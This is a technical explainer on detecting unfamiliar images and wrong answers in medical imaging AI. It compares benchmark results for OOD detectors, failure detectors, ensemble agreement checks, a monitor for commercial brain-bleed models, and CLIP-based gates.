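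The other first-place results depend much more on the datasets. MDSEns needs OOD images taken with different equipment, preferably with some available for tuning. Counting grey levels works when overall brightness changes, and the pasted-anomaly method works when the anomalies resemble pasted ones.

PRISM, a newer method, is designed to keep the advantage of early layers without tuning on OOD images. It joins the features from all the chosen layers into one list, then multiplies a Mahalanobis distance within the main directions by the residual outside them. Krumpl and colleagues report that it has the best average AUROC across photographs, medical images and industrial inspection, with the same settings throughout. So far, only the method's designers have reported this result. Their medical test is OpenMIBOOD, where most near-OOD sets also differ in equipment, so a hospital would still need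 to test PRISM on unfamiliar diseases imaged with its own scanners.

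## Why foreign images are caught and unseen diseases are missed

If a hospital replaces its MRI scanner and rescans a patient whose brain hasn't changed, every pixel will be a slightly different grey, but the diagnosis may not be affected at all. If the hospital keeps the old scanner and the patient develops a small lesion of a kind the model never saw in training, very few pixels will change, even though the lesion may be the most important thing in the scan.

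Suppose a CT slice has 512 by 512 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If a new scanner shifts all 262,144 pixels by 0.05, the Euclidean distance between the old and new slices is 25.6. A round lesion 20 pixels across covers about 314 pixels, and changing each of those by 0.3 gives a distance of only 5.3. A detector that scored images by this distance would score the harmless scanner change nearly five times as high as the lesion.

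Most detectors use a network's features instead of pixels, but they often show the same pattern of catching foreign images and missing unseen diseases. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, no method beat chance at detecting unseen chest diseases. DIsoN's average AUROC was 98.3% for slides with foreign stains but 69.0% for other tumour types.

### What a classifier leaves out

Training teaches a classifier only to tell its known labels apart. A chest model that distinguishes pneumonia from effusion needs features that respond to hazy patches and to fluid. A feature that responds to a small round nodule would not help with this task, so the model's last layers may not have one.

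A new disease may differ from the familiar images only in ways that the features leave out. In that case, no detector that relies on those features can find it. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of an ordinary film and $\varphi(x')$ those of a film with the unseen disease. If $\varphi(x') = \varphi(x)$, then

$$s(\varphi(x')) = s(\varphi(x)) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

Switching from the Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours doesn't help, and neither does adding the logits, because the network computes them from the same features.

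A new scanner or stain changes the whole image, so a detector that uses features from the model's early layers can detect the change from edges, textures and colours. Those layers may also respond to a small lesion, but many detectors average each feature grid over the image. A lesion covering one eight-hundredth of the slice then contributes only about one eight-hundredth of the average.

This explains how a detector could miss a disease, but it doesn't prove that detectors usually do. Training doesn't reward a network for keeping information its task doesn't require, but the network may keep some anyway, so how much remains has to be measured.

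### A new tumour on the same scanner

The tumour slides in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark allow such a measurement because the sets vary in how they differ from the familiar crops, which show human breast cancer. Domains 5 and 7 show other human tumours but share the familiar crops' institution, scanner type and staining protocol. Domain 6a differs in tumour, species, scanner and institution.

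The table gives AUROCs in percent for three detectors. MDSEns includes early layers, while the plain Mahalanobis distance uses only the last feature layer.

| Slides | What differs from the familiar slides | MDSEns | Mahalanobis, last layer | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1b | mainly the scanner | 98.56 | 56.89 | 51.71 |
| Domain 1c | mainly the scanner | 99.82 | 60.31 | 55.02 |
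| Domain 5 | tumour type | 71.50 | 63.67 | 60.16 |
| Domain 7 | tumour type | 73.78 | 52.45 | 53.71 |
| Domain 6a | tumour type, species, scanner, institution | 98.95 | 62.64 | 54.09 |

MDSEns separates domain 6a almost perfectly but does much worse on domain 5. In the scanner-only rows, a change of scanner alone produces an AUROC of about 99, which supports Gutbrod and colleagues' warning about MDSEns's scores. The method could have scored just as high on domain 6a even if the tumours there had looked exactly like breast cancer.

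The difference is even larger at a working threshold. To catch 95% of the crops from domain 6a, MDSEns would flag about 2% of the familiar crops. For domain 5, it would flag 84%. (The paper defines FPR@95 the other way round, but its figures for these slides are all multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 familiar test crops.)

The last feature layer seems to contain little information about either kind of change. Its AUROC is about 63 for both domain 5 and domain 6a, so adding a new species, scanner and institution made no visible difference. Random alterations to the training crops, including their colour and contrast, probably contributed to this, because they reward a network for ignoring such changes.

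The comparison is limited because MDSEns learned its layer weights from examples of all seven near-OOD domains, five of which differ from the familiar slides in equipment or staining. Weights learned only from new tumours might have detected domain 5 better. The AUROC of 71.50 also shows that the layers contain some information about the new tumour, or at least about those particular slides. Missing these slides may do no harm, since the model's labels for dividing cells still apply.

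### Strokes or different scanners?

In the same benchmark's brain MRI tests, several detectors are excellent at flagging scans with strokes or large tumours, for which the Alzheimer's model has no label. This seems to contradict the explanation, but those scans come from other collections, so they differ from the familiar scans in more than disease.

The researchers also held back all T1-weighted scans from one scanner model in the familiar collection. These scans have the same two diagnoses as the familiar ones, so a detector can't use a new disease to recognise them.

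| Scans | MDSEns | ViM | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, unfamiliar scanner | 100.00 | 97.63 | 54.54 |
| Strokes, from another collection | 98.47 | 98.19 | 63.28 |
| Large tumours, from another collection | 99.98 | 97.01 | 49.29 |

ViM detected the unfamiliar scanner slightly better than the large tumours, so the scores for strokes and tumours could come entirely from differences in equipment and processing. The tumours affect large parts of the brain and probably change some features, but the benchmark can't separate this effect from those differences. A fairer test would compare scans with and without strokes from the same scanners.

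Lotfi and colleagues' brain-tumour test came closer to this, because a detector couldn't score well just by flagging images from a new hospital. Their detector's AUROC for stroke was only 0.590. The model and detector were different from those in the ViM test, so this result doesn't prove that ViM's 98.19 came from scanner differences, but it makes that more likely.

These scans also show that a classifier doesn't always discard a change in appearance. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from only the last feature layer, had an AUROC of 92.62 for the unfamiliar brain scanner, compared with about 57 to 60 for the unfamiliar slide scanners. The information a network keeps depends on its data and training, so developers can't assume that the last layer is unaffected by the scanner or that it responds to diseases.

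### The case against detectors built on classifiers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better benchmarks or scores won't solve this problem. Feature-based detectors test whether an image has unusual features, while confidence-based detectors test whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. In their view, neither test shows whether an image comes from a different distribution.

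Their simplest example is a network that distinguishes aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It doesn't need the features that separate cats from dogs to tell a cat from a truck. When the researchers gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537. An unseen disease that resembles a known one could go undetected in the same way.

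To find out how common this is in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD photographs. Even with examples of both, an advantage no real detector has, the classifier confused some of the images. Its remaining error is a reasonable estimate of how much information the features are missing. But it isn't irreducible for every feature-based method, as they claim, because a nonlinear detector can sometimes separate images that a linear one can't.

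Useful features can also be present but hard to pick out. Using OOD examples to choose the best directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set could make detection worse on others.

Many familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and a model's confidence can be low even though the image is not OOD. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A chest film showing two diseases could cause the same problem for a model that has to choose one label.

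### Possible replies

Li and colleagues found that combining features and confidence in one detector helped with some models and OOD sets but not others. The argument for combining them is that they fail on different images. But if an unseen disease has the same features as a known one, its logits are the same too, so neither signal can distinguish the two diseases.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble shrinks as they train on more familiar data, which weakens the case for using it to detect unfamiliar images. Supporters can argue that disagreement measures missing knowledge, which an unfamiliar image should reveal. But with unlimited familiar data, the models would all agree, even though unseen diseases would still exist. In a test with three labels, detection got worse as the training set grew. Medical collections are usually small, however, so this problem is less serious in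 most hospitals than in theory.

Another reply is to drop the classifier and model the familiar images directly. But the odds that an image $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

and a density model estimates only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model correctly centred on 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.921. It does better because it ranks values by how far to the right they are, and the OOD values happen to be on the right.

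The same formula is a problem for the researchers' own proposal to develop methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from another distribution. Estimating this probability requires an assumption about $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, and there are no data on which to base one for a disease that nobody has imaged. Every detector therefore has to rely on a substitute, such as distance in feature space. This distance works well for detecting a foreign stain if the features respond to colour, but poorly for detecting a tumour that resembles a known tumour.

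The experiments also used photographs and text, not medical images. Feature-based detectors rank higher on medical benchmarks, so the size of the problem may differ for medical images. But much of that advantage seems to come from detecting changes in equipment, which does little to help a hospital catch unseen diseases.

### Unknown skin lesions

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanoma from nevi (ordinary moles), then tested them on two unseen diseases: actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless warty growths). All the familiar and unfamiliar lesions in this comparison came from the same public archive, so the image source did not change.

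The main network was less confident about both kinds of keratosis than about nevi. But its confidence was similar for keratoses and melanomas, with no significant difference for either actinic ($P = 0.754$) or seborrheic keratoses ($P = 0.480$). These tests don't prove that the confidence levels were equal, but they suggest that a confidence threshold low enough to accept most melanomas would also accept many keratoses, while a stricter one would withhold the model's answer on many melanomas.

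Giving the networks a way to abstain didn't help. Young and colleagues trained some of them with a method called the gambler's loss, which lets a network abstain on difficult images. These networks abstained on keratoses no more often than on melanomas. The training images contained only melanomas and nevi, so the networks probably learned to abstain when a lesion could be either, and they couldn't learn what a third diagnosis looks like.

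In the same study, researchers rotated or flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. None of this changes the lesion, but it led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Because a model can fail after changes in appearance that shouldn't matter, a detector that flags such changes, as in the thought experiment about the new scanner, isn't necessarily wasting a doctor's time.

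### Training on rare diseases

Most medical image collections contain some diseases too rare to have their own label. Developers can keep the images of these diseases and either group them under an "other" label or train the model to give low-confidence predictions for them. They hope the model will then treat diseases missing from the collection the same way.

How well an "other" group works depends on whether the unseen diseases resemble the ones in it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A skin model trained with rare rashes as "other" might recognise another rash as unfamiliar but call a rare tumour a melanoma.

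*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its familiar slides showed the two most common types of lung cancer. One method it tested, outlier exposure, trains a model to be unsure on sample OOD images, here 516 slides of kidney cancer. In one test, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 85.58% for breast cancer, compared with 78.08% for the top probability of a model trained without the kidney slides. In a separate test on rare lung cancers, its AUROC was only 69.44%, compared with 79.68% for the Mahalanobis distance. A network presumably learns little about the differences between lung cancers from kidney slides.

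Outlier exposure can also make the model less robust. In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs, it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. In a hospital, it could similarly improve detection but make the model less accurate on images from a new scanner.

### Features from large pretrained models

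If a classifier misses a disease because its training didn't require it to learn the relevant features, a network trained for many more purposes may have learned them. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes usually improves detection. But overlapping features still caused more than 5% error on a difficult set of photographs, even in the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

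Kahya and colleagues apply this idea to pathology with a detector called ZIO. It uses a pretrained model that converts slides and text into comparable lists of numbers, and needs no further training:

1. The text part of the model encodes phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma", using several names for each familiar disease. The average is that disease's text prototype, $w_c^{\text{text}}$.
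2. The image part encodes one example slide of the disease, which gives an image prototype, $w_c^{\text{image}}$.
3. The software averages the two prototypes and scales the result to unit length, which gives $w_c$.
4. It encodes each new slide as $z$, also of unit length, and compares it with every familiar disease. With the sign reversed so that a higher score means a less familiar slide, the score is

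$$s(x) = -\max_c \; z^{\top} w_c$$

The table shows how ZIO performed as the OOD slides became more like the familiar lung cancers.

| OOD slides | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Slides with another kind of stain | 99.96% |
| Brain, skin and womb cancers | 93.65–99.08% |
| Gland-forming cancers of the breast, bowel and pancreas | 95.12–98.79% |
| Benign lung findings, such as inflammation and scarring | 97.34–97.59% |
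| Rare lung cancers | 87.04% |

Rare cancers of the same organ are clearly the hardest group, although the decline is not steady. Even an AUROC above 95% can leave many misses. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar slides, ZIO also accepted 22.6% of the slides in one breast-cancer collection.

On the same slides, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of about 91% to 95% for cancers of other organs but only 72% to 80% within the lung. Kahya and colleagues attribute ZIO's lead to its method, because all the detectors started with the same pretrained features. But they applied the competing detectors to a network that took those features and was trained to distinguish the two lung cancers. ZIO did not use this network. Its lead may therefore come partly from keeping information that a two-label classifier discards, which would be consistent with the explanation of missed diseases.

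Some of that information could again be about the slides' source. In the lung test, the familiar slides came from one collection, the benign findings from a second and the rare cancers from a third. The third collection also has 623 slides of the two common lung cancers, and comparing the rare cancers with those would be a cleaner test.

The evidence from brain tumours is better because all the slides came from one collection. With seven rare tumour types as the familiar set, ZIO had an AUROC of 97.01% for lymphomas and other blood-cell disorders, 96.96% for meningiomas and 92.55% for all 118 types outside the familiar set. At the usual threshold, it accepted 28.0% of slides from those 118 types as familiar. A version that used features from small patches instead of the whole slide had an AUROC of only 74.93%, perhaps because a patch doesn't show enough of the surrounding tissue.

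These tumours were new to the detector, but the pretrained model may have learned from slides and reports of many rare cancers. That is a good reason to use such a model for rare diseases that pathologists already know. If a disease is also missing from the pretraining data, the model may lack the features needed to recognise it, just as the smaller classifier does.

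## Detecting unfamiliar images versus detecting wrong answers

OOD detection is meant to catch unfamiliar images, while failure detection is meant to catch wrong answers, whatever their cause. Hospitals check images to avoid acting on wrong answers, but a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Many studies test a detector on unfamiliar images and then recommend it for preventing errors, which makes sense only if the unfamiliar images and the wrong answers are largely the same cases.

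### A perfect detector that misses most errors

Suppose a model reads 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The counts are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar image | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model is wrong on 30% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones, so unfamiliarity is a useful warning. But most of the errors are on familiar images, because familiar images are nine times as common. A perfect OOD detector would reject exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. It would catch 30 of the 75 errors and discard 70 correct answers. The error rate among the accepted images would fall from 7.5% to 5%, and further improvements in OOD detection could not lower it.

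A perfect failure detector would reject only the 75 wrong answers. No such detector exists, but a mediocre one could do better here than the perfect OOD detector. If it also rejected 100 images, including 50 of the 75 errors, 25 errors would remain among the 900 accepted images, an error rate of 2.8%.

### The case for targeting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a check by how well it discards incorrect predictions. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

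$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A perfect check accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else. As in the liver study that sorted scans by Dice score, the right decision on an image depends on the model.

With this definition, there is no need to decide where "out-of-distribution" (OOD) begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of everyday photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of these steps is an obvious boundary. If the photographs count as OOD from the first step on, a perfect OOD detector discards about four correct answers at that step for every error it catches.

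They then measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They knew which test images were OOD, so they could simulate its decisions. They used two network architectures and 27 OOD sets, which contained new classes, blurred or otherwise altered images, or adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a model). With new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on the other sets, where it also discarded many correct answers.

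The figure for new classes probably overstates how well OOD detection would work in a hospital, because it depends on how common the new classes are in the test. Suppose a model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and, inevitably, on every image of a new class. If a test adds 1,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 10, the detector catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%.

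A detector chosen for its OOD results can also be a poor choice for catching errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. The detector Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not have the same lead in catching OOD images.

The two aims even require different training data. A detector of unfamiliar images should learn from every training image, but a failure detector works better without the images that the model gets wrong, since these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct. All these experiments used small everyday photographs, so they are better evidence that the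 two aims differ than of how much they differ in medical imaging.

### What a lucky answer is worth

Supporters of OOD detection can reply that the 70 discarded answers were of little use anyway. The invented table gives the model's accuracy on unfamiliar images, but a hospital that has just installed a new scanner doesn't know whether the model will be right on 70 of the next 100 scans or on 20. Until someone has measured that accuracy, a doctor can't rely on the model's answers, even the correct ones.

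This is a good reason to withhold the answers at first, but not permanently. Once a radiologist has labelled a sample of scans from the new scanner, the hospital can estimate the model's accuracy on them. If it is 95%, continuing to reject the scans because they look unfamiliar would discard mostly correct answers. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) points out that every scan from a new hospital is technically OOD, although the model may fail on only some of them.

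New diseases are another reason to keep checking for unfamiliar images. Some failure detectors learn from examples of the model's past errors, and there are no such examples for a disease nobody has collected images of. Li and colleagues note that a model cannot correctly label an image from a class that was absent from its training data. Developers can't estimate how many of these errors a failure detector would miss, because they have no labelled cases to test it on. OOD detectors don't need such labels, but they often miss new diseases too, so the weakness in failure detection doesn't show that OOD detection would solve the problem.

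The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because even Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in tests of failure detection, which researchers rarely do. The remaining dispute is mainly about how to count a right answer that the model reached for a bad reason.

### Coverage and risk

Any check can lower the error rate by withholding more answers, so a fair comparison has to count both. Coverage is the share of images for which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the average error on those images. If image $i$ has confidence $\kappa_i$ and error $r_i$, and the system answers only when the confidence is at least $\tau$, then for $N$ images

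$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \ge \tau) \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \ge \tau)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \ge \tau)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a classifier, $r_i$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For segmentation, it can be 1 minus the Dice score.

Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the risk-coverage curve. Here is an example with five cases, starting with the most confident answer:

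| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In this example it is 0.20, the average of the last column. Ranking both wrong answers last would give 0.13, the best possible value with two errors in five cases. A random order would give 0.40 on average, the same as the model's overall error rate.

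AURC also improves when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a better model gets the fifth case right and is wrong only on the third. Its AURC improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its confidence is now useless for picking out the error, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers falls from 0.83 to 0.50. Zenk and colleagues consider it an advantage that AURC reflects both the model and the check, since the combination affects the patient. However, this means an improvement in AURC may not come from the check.

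For segmentation, AURC also accounts for how bad each error is. Zenk and colleagues give an example of four scans with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the confidence ranking changes a rank correlation as much as swapping the last two. But the first swap raises the AURC by 0.10, because it puts a poor outline ahead of a good one, while the second raises it by only 0.002. A clinic works at a single level of coverage, however, so it also needs to look at the curve near that level.

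### Rulers on skin and writing on ultrasound

In medical images, the detectors that are best at finding unfamiliar images are often poor at finding wrong answers, and vice versa. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, scored 16 detectors on both aims. They trained models to classify skin lesions in photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations as the OOD sets. The possible diagnoses stayed the same, so the models could still classify the OOD images correctly.

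The table gives AUROCs in percent for one of the two network architectures the researchers tested. DICE is a confidence-based method unrelated to the Dice score. Its results are an upper bound because the researchers tuned it on OOD images.

| Detector | Finding rulers | Finding errors, skin | Finding annotations | Finding errors, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
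| Deep ensemble | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| DICE | 68.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 80.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 | 53.9 |

On ultrasound, the Mahalanobis distance was far better than the top probability at finding annotated images but barely better than guessing at finding errors. The contrast was weaker on skin photographs, where the Mahalanobis distance was about two points behind the top probability at finding errors. No detector was good at finding errors, and the best scored 70.9%.

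To test whether the rulers and annotations had changed the diagnosis, Anthony and Kamnitsas also covered each one by hand with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the model again. Some answers were right only while the ruler or annotation was visible, which is the best evidence that some correct answers on unfamiliar images are luck. Withholding answers with a low top probability made the remaining answers more accurate, but among those on OOD images, it raised the share that were right only because of the artefact. A failure detector scores better for accepting such answers, even though the model may fail once the artefact no longer happens to go with the right diagnosis.

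Using the Mahalanobis distance instead removed more of the OOD images but sometimes left the remaining answers less accurate than with no check. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend applying both checks in turn, which gave the most trustworthy answers in their test. The combination also withheld more answers than either check alone. Showing that it is better than making one check stricter would require comparing the options at the same coverage.

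### Agreement between outlines

For segmentation, checking whether several models draw the same outline seems to be a good way to find errors. Zenk and colleagues compared failure detectors on six collections of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans. Most of the test sets included a realistic change from the training data, such as scans from new hospitals or scanner makers. The kidney set had no such change but still contained many scans that the models outlined badly, and even a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged them.

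The best method trained an ensemble of five networks and measured how far their outlines overlapped. For $M$ outlines $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the confidence is the average Dice score over all pairs:

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{a<b} \text{Dice}(y_a, y_b)$$

Five networks give ten pairs. If four produce identical outlines and the fifth marks a different region entirely, six pairs score 1 and four score 0, so the confidence is 0.6. Averaging each pixel's uncertainty over the scan is a common alternative, but it works less well. Uncertainty is often high along edges, so a large organ with a long edge can get a high average even if its outline is good.

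On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with averaged uncertainty, which means the mean Dice score of the accepted scans was more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. Part of the gain came from the ensemble's better outlines, but on most collections its confidence also ranked the scans better. The same pairwise score applied to one network run several times with dropout was a close second, and it requires training only one model.

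Zenk and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance ranked first at detecting OOD scans on most of the collections, but was not among the best at detecting bad outlines. This matches the breast ultrasound result, although the task was different and the scans were much larger.

Agreement helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Some prostate scans showed a coil in the rectum, which no training scan had. The networks failed badly on these scans, but their outlines were often unstable, which made the failures detectable. On one kidney scan, all five networks marked tissue beyond the kidneys, so the agreement score was high and the failure went undetected. The agreement score also doesn't estimate the true Dice score. The two were far apart on one COVID-19 scan, so a hospital can't assume that an agreement score of 0.9 means a Dice score near 0.9.

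### Checking a closed commercial model

Hospitals often can't inspect or retrain the models they buy. The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which researchers at Stanford published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, works without access to the product's internals. The version they tested checks software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by some of its developers, describe how it works:

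1. The hospital's commercial model reads the scan and reports whether there is a bleed.
2. Five other networks, with different architectures but trained for the same task, read the same scan.
3. The software counts how many of the five agree with the commercial model, which gives a score from 0% to 100%.
4. Depending on the score, it tells the radiologist to have more, similar or less confidence in the commercial model's answer.

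According to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, researchers tested EMM on more than 2,900 scans with one commercial and one open-source model. EMM increased confidence in over half the cases and failed to flag a wrong answer in 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, EMM could have missed a large share of the errors. For example, if a model were wrong on 10% of scans, EMM would have missed 40% of its errors.

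The benefit of alerts depended on what the commercial model reported. When it reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy far outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeding was. Stanford Medicine reports a relative gain of up to 38%, with under 1% false alarms. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 69%, for example, would be a 38% relative gain.

When the model reported no bleed, the alerts were worthwhile only where bleeding was fairly common, as in emergency departments. On hospital wards and in outpatient clinics, where bleeding is less common, the extra reviews outweighed the gain. As a hypothetical example, suppose the monitor flags 80% of missed bleeds and 5% of correct negative answers. If 50 of 1,000 negative answers are wrong, it catches 40 missed bleeds and raises about 48 false alarms. If only 5 are wrong, it catches 4 missed bleeds and raises about 50 false alarms.

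EMM often failed on very faint bleeds and on features that closely resembled blood. Radiologists also find these hard, so the monitor may give the least help on the scans where a second opinion would be most useful. Its accuracy differed by sex, age and race. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only uncertainty, and that faulty input data and poor image quality can also harm a model's performance. A hospital would need labelled scans to train the five networks for each new task, though most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training data.

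### The cost of abstaining

Withholding doubtful answers can mean losing many answers for a small gain in accuracy. Wesp, Schachtner and colleagues (2024), in *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT*, trained 20 networks to estimate the ages of people between 15 and 30 from the growth of their collarbones. They then tested the networks on 300 scans and withheld the estimates on which the networks disagreed most.

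| Estimates withheld | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.65 years | 7.32 years |
| 20% | 1.57 years | 5.44 years |
| 50% | 1.35 years | 5.32 years |

Withholding estimates for half the people reduced the average error by less than four months. The system had to withhold more than 82.9% of its estimates before its largest error fell below that of an idealised human reader. Withholding the first 20% helped more, because they included the two worst cases. In one, the collarbone had an unusual shape, and in the other, disease had apparently destroyed part of the bone. Disagreement between the networks therefore caught two scans that a check for unusual anatomy should also have caught.

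Letting a model abstain can improve accuracy more when the images are worse. In *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022) added noise to three collections of small medical images and let their models abstain. Average accuracy rose by 16% to 24%, but the models withheld slightly more than half of their answers.

### Which aim suits which use

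OOD detection is suited to screening out images for which the model has no meaningful answer, such as a knee film sent to a chest model. The model may be very confident about such an image, so a failure detector based on confidence could let it through. OOD detection also suits the first weeks with a new scanner or a new group of patients, before anyone has measured the model's accuracy on them. After that, the hospital should base its rules on the errors it has found.

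Failure detection is more useful when a radiologist reads every scan and wants to know which of the model's answers to distrust. An alert that only flags an unfamiliar scanner wastes the radiologist's time if the answer is right, and most wrong answers may be on ordinary scans anyway. Failure detection is also more useful in research projects that measure organs on thousands of scans, where someone has to decide which outlines to correct by hand.

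A system that issues results without a human reader needs both checks. In the invented example, rejecting the 100 unfamiliar images leaves 45 errors among 900. If a failure detector then withholds the 60 most doubtful answers, 30 of which are wrong, 15 errors remain among 840, or 1.8%. However, 160 of the 1,000 patients have to wait for a human to read their images, and neither check catches a confident wrong answer on a familiar-looking image.

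## General vision-language models and unsuitable images

A general vision-language model accepts both images and text. Developers train it on a large mix of photographs, diagrams, documents and medical images with accompanying text, so a user can ask the same model about a knee film, a rash or a receipt. None of these is clearly outside its training distribution. Its training data may include very few examples of a rare disease, but whether an image is unfamiliar no longer distinguishes a misrouted film from a useful one.

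An image's suitability depends instead on the question. A knee film is suitable for "Is there a fracture?" but not for "Is there pneumonia?" A blank or missing image is unsuitable for both.

A hospital could use a general vision-language model to screen images for another program or have it read the images directly. When reading an image, the model can reply that the film shows a knee rather than the expected body part, which a classifier with fixed labels cannot do, though nothing in the model's design forces it to.

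### Comparing an image with descriptions

Gates often use a simpler kind of vision-language model that doesn't write text, of which CLIP is the best-known example. Like the pretrained model behind the pathology detector ZIO, CLIP converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, here $v$ for an image and $t$ for a text. Training on captioned images brings each image's list closer to its caption's.

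To build a gate, developers write a description of each permitted kind of image, such as "a retinal photograph showing diabetic retinopathy". The similarity between the image and description $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{v \cdot t_j}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_j \rVert}$$

The simplest detector score, as in ZIO, is the highest similarity with its sign reversed. A popular alternative, maximum concept matching (MCM), first applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

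$$s(x) = -\max_j \frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}}$$

MCM needs no training images, but it has the same weakness as any softmax. For example, a retinal photograph might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.26 to two permitted descriptions, while a photograph of a cat has 0.12 and 0.06. With $\tau = 0.02$, the top probability is 0.88 for the retina and 0.95 for the cat. The cat therefore seems more familiar, although its lower raw similarities would have distinguished it from the retina.

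One possible remedy is to add descriptions of images the gate should reject, such as "a photograph of an animal", so that the cat has a better match. Writing a description is much easier than collecting foreign images, but someone still has to think of each kind of image.

### Medical models as gates

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, tested CLIP-like models on three kinds of medical image. Each test had two permitted labels and three kinds of unsuitable image:

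- For retinal photographs (normal or diabetic retinopathy), the unlisted diseases were glaucoma and macular degeneration, and the wrong kind of image was an ultra-wide-field photograph.
- For chest X-rays (normal or pneumonia), the unlisted disease was COVID-19 pneumonia, and the wrong kind of image was a CT scan.
- For lung tissue (benign or adenocarcinoma), the unlisted disease was another lung cancer, and the wrong kind of image was colon tissue.

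The third kind was always an everyday photograph. The researchers compared simple descriptions with detailed ones that GPT-4o wrote and clinicians checked. The detailed descriptions added information such as the organ and the lesion's appearance. The table gives AUROCs in percent for MCM, using the model that best recognised the permitted labels in each field.

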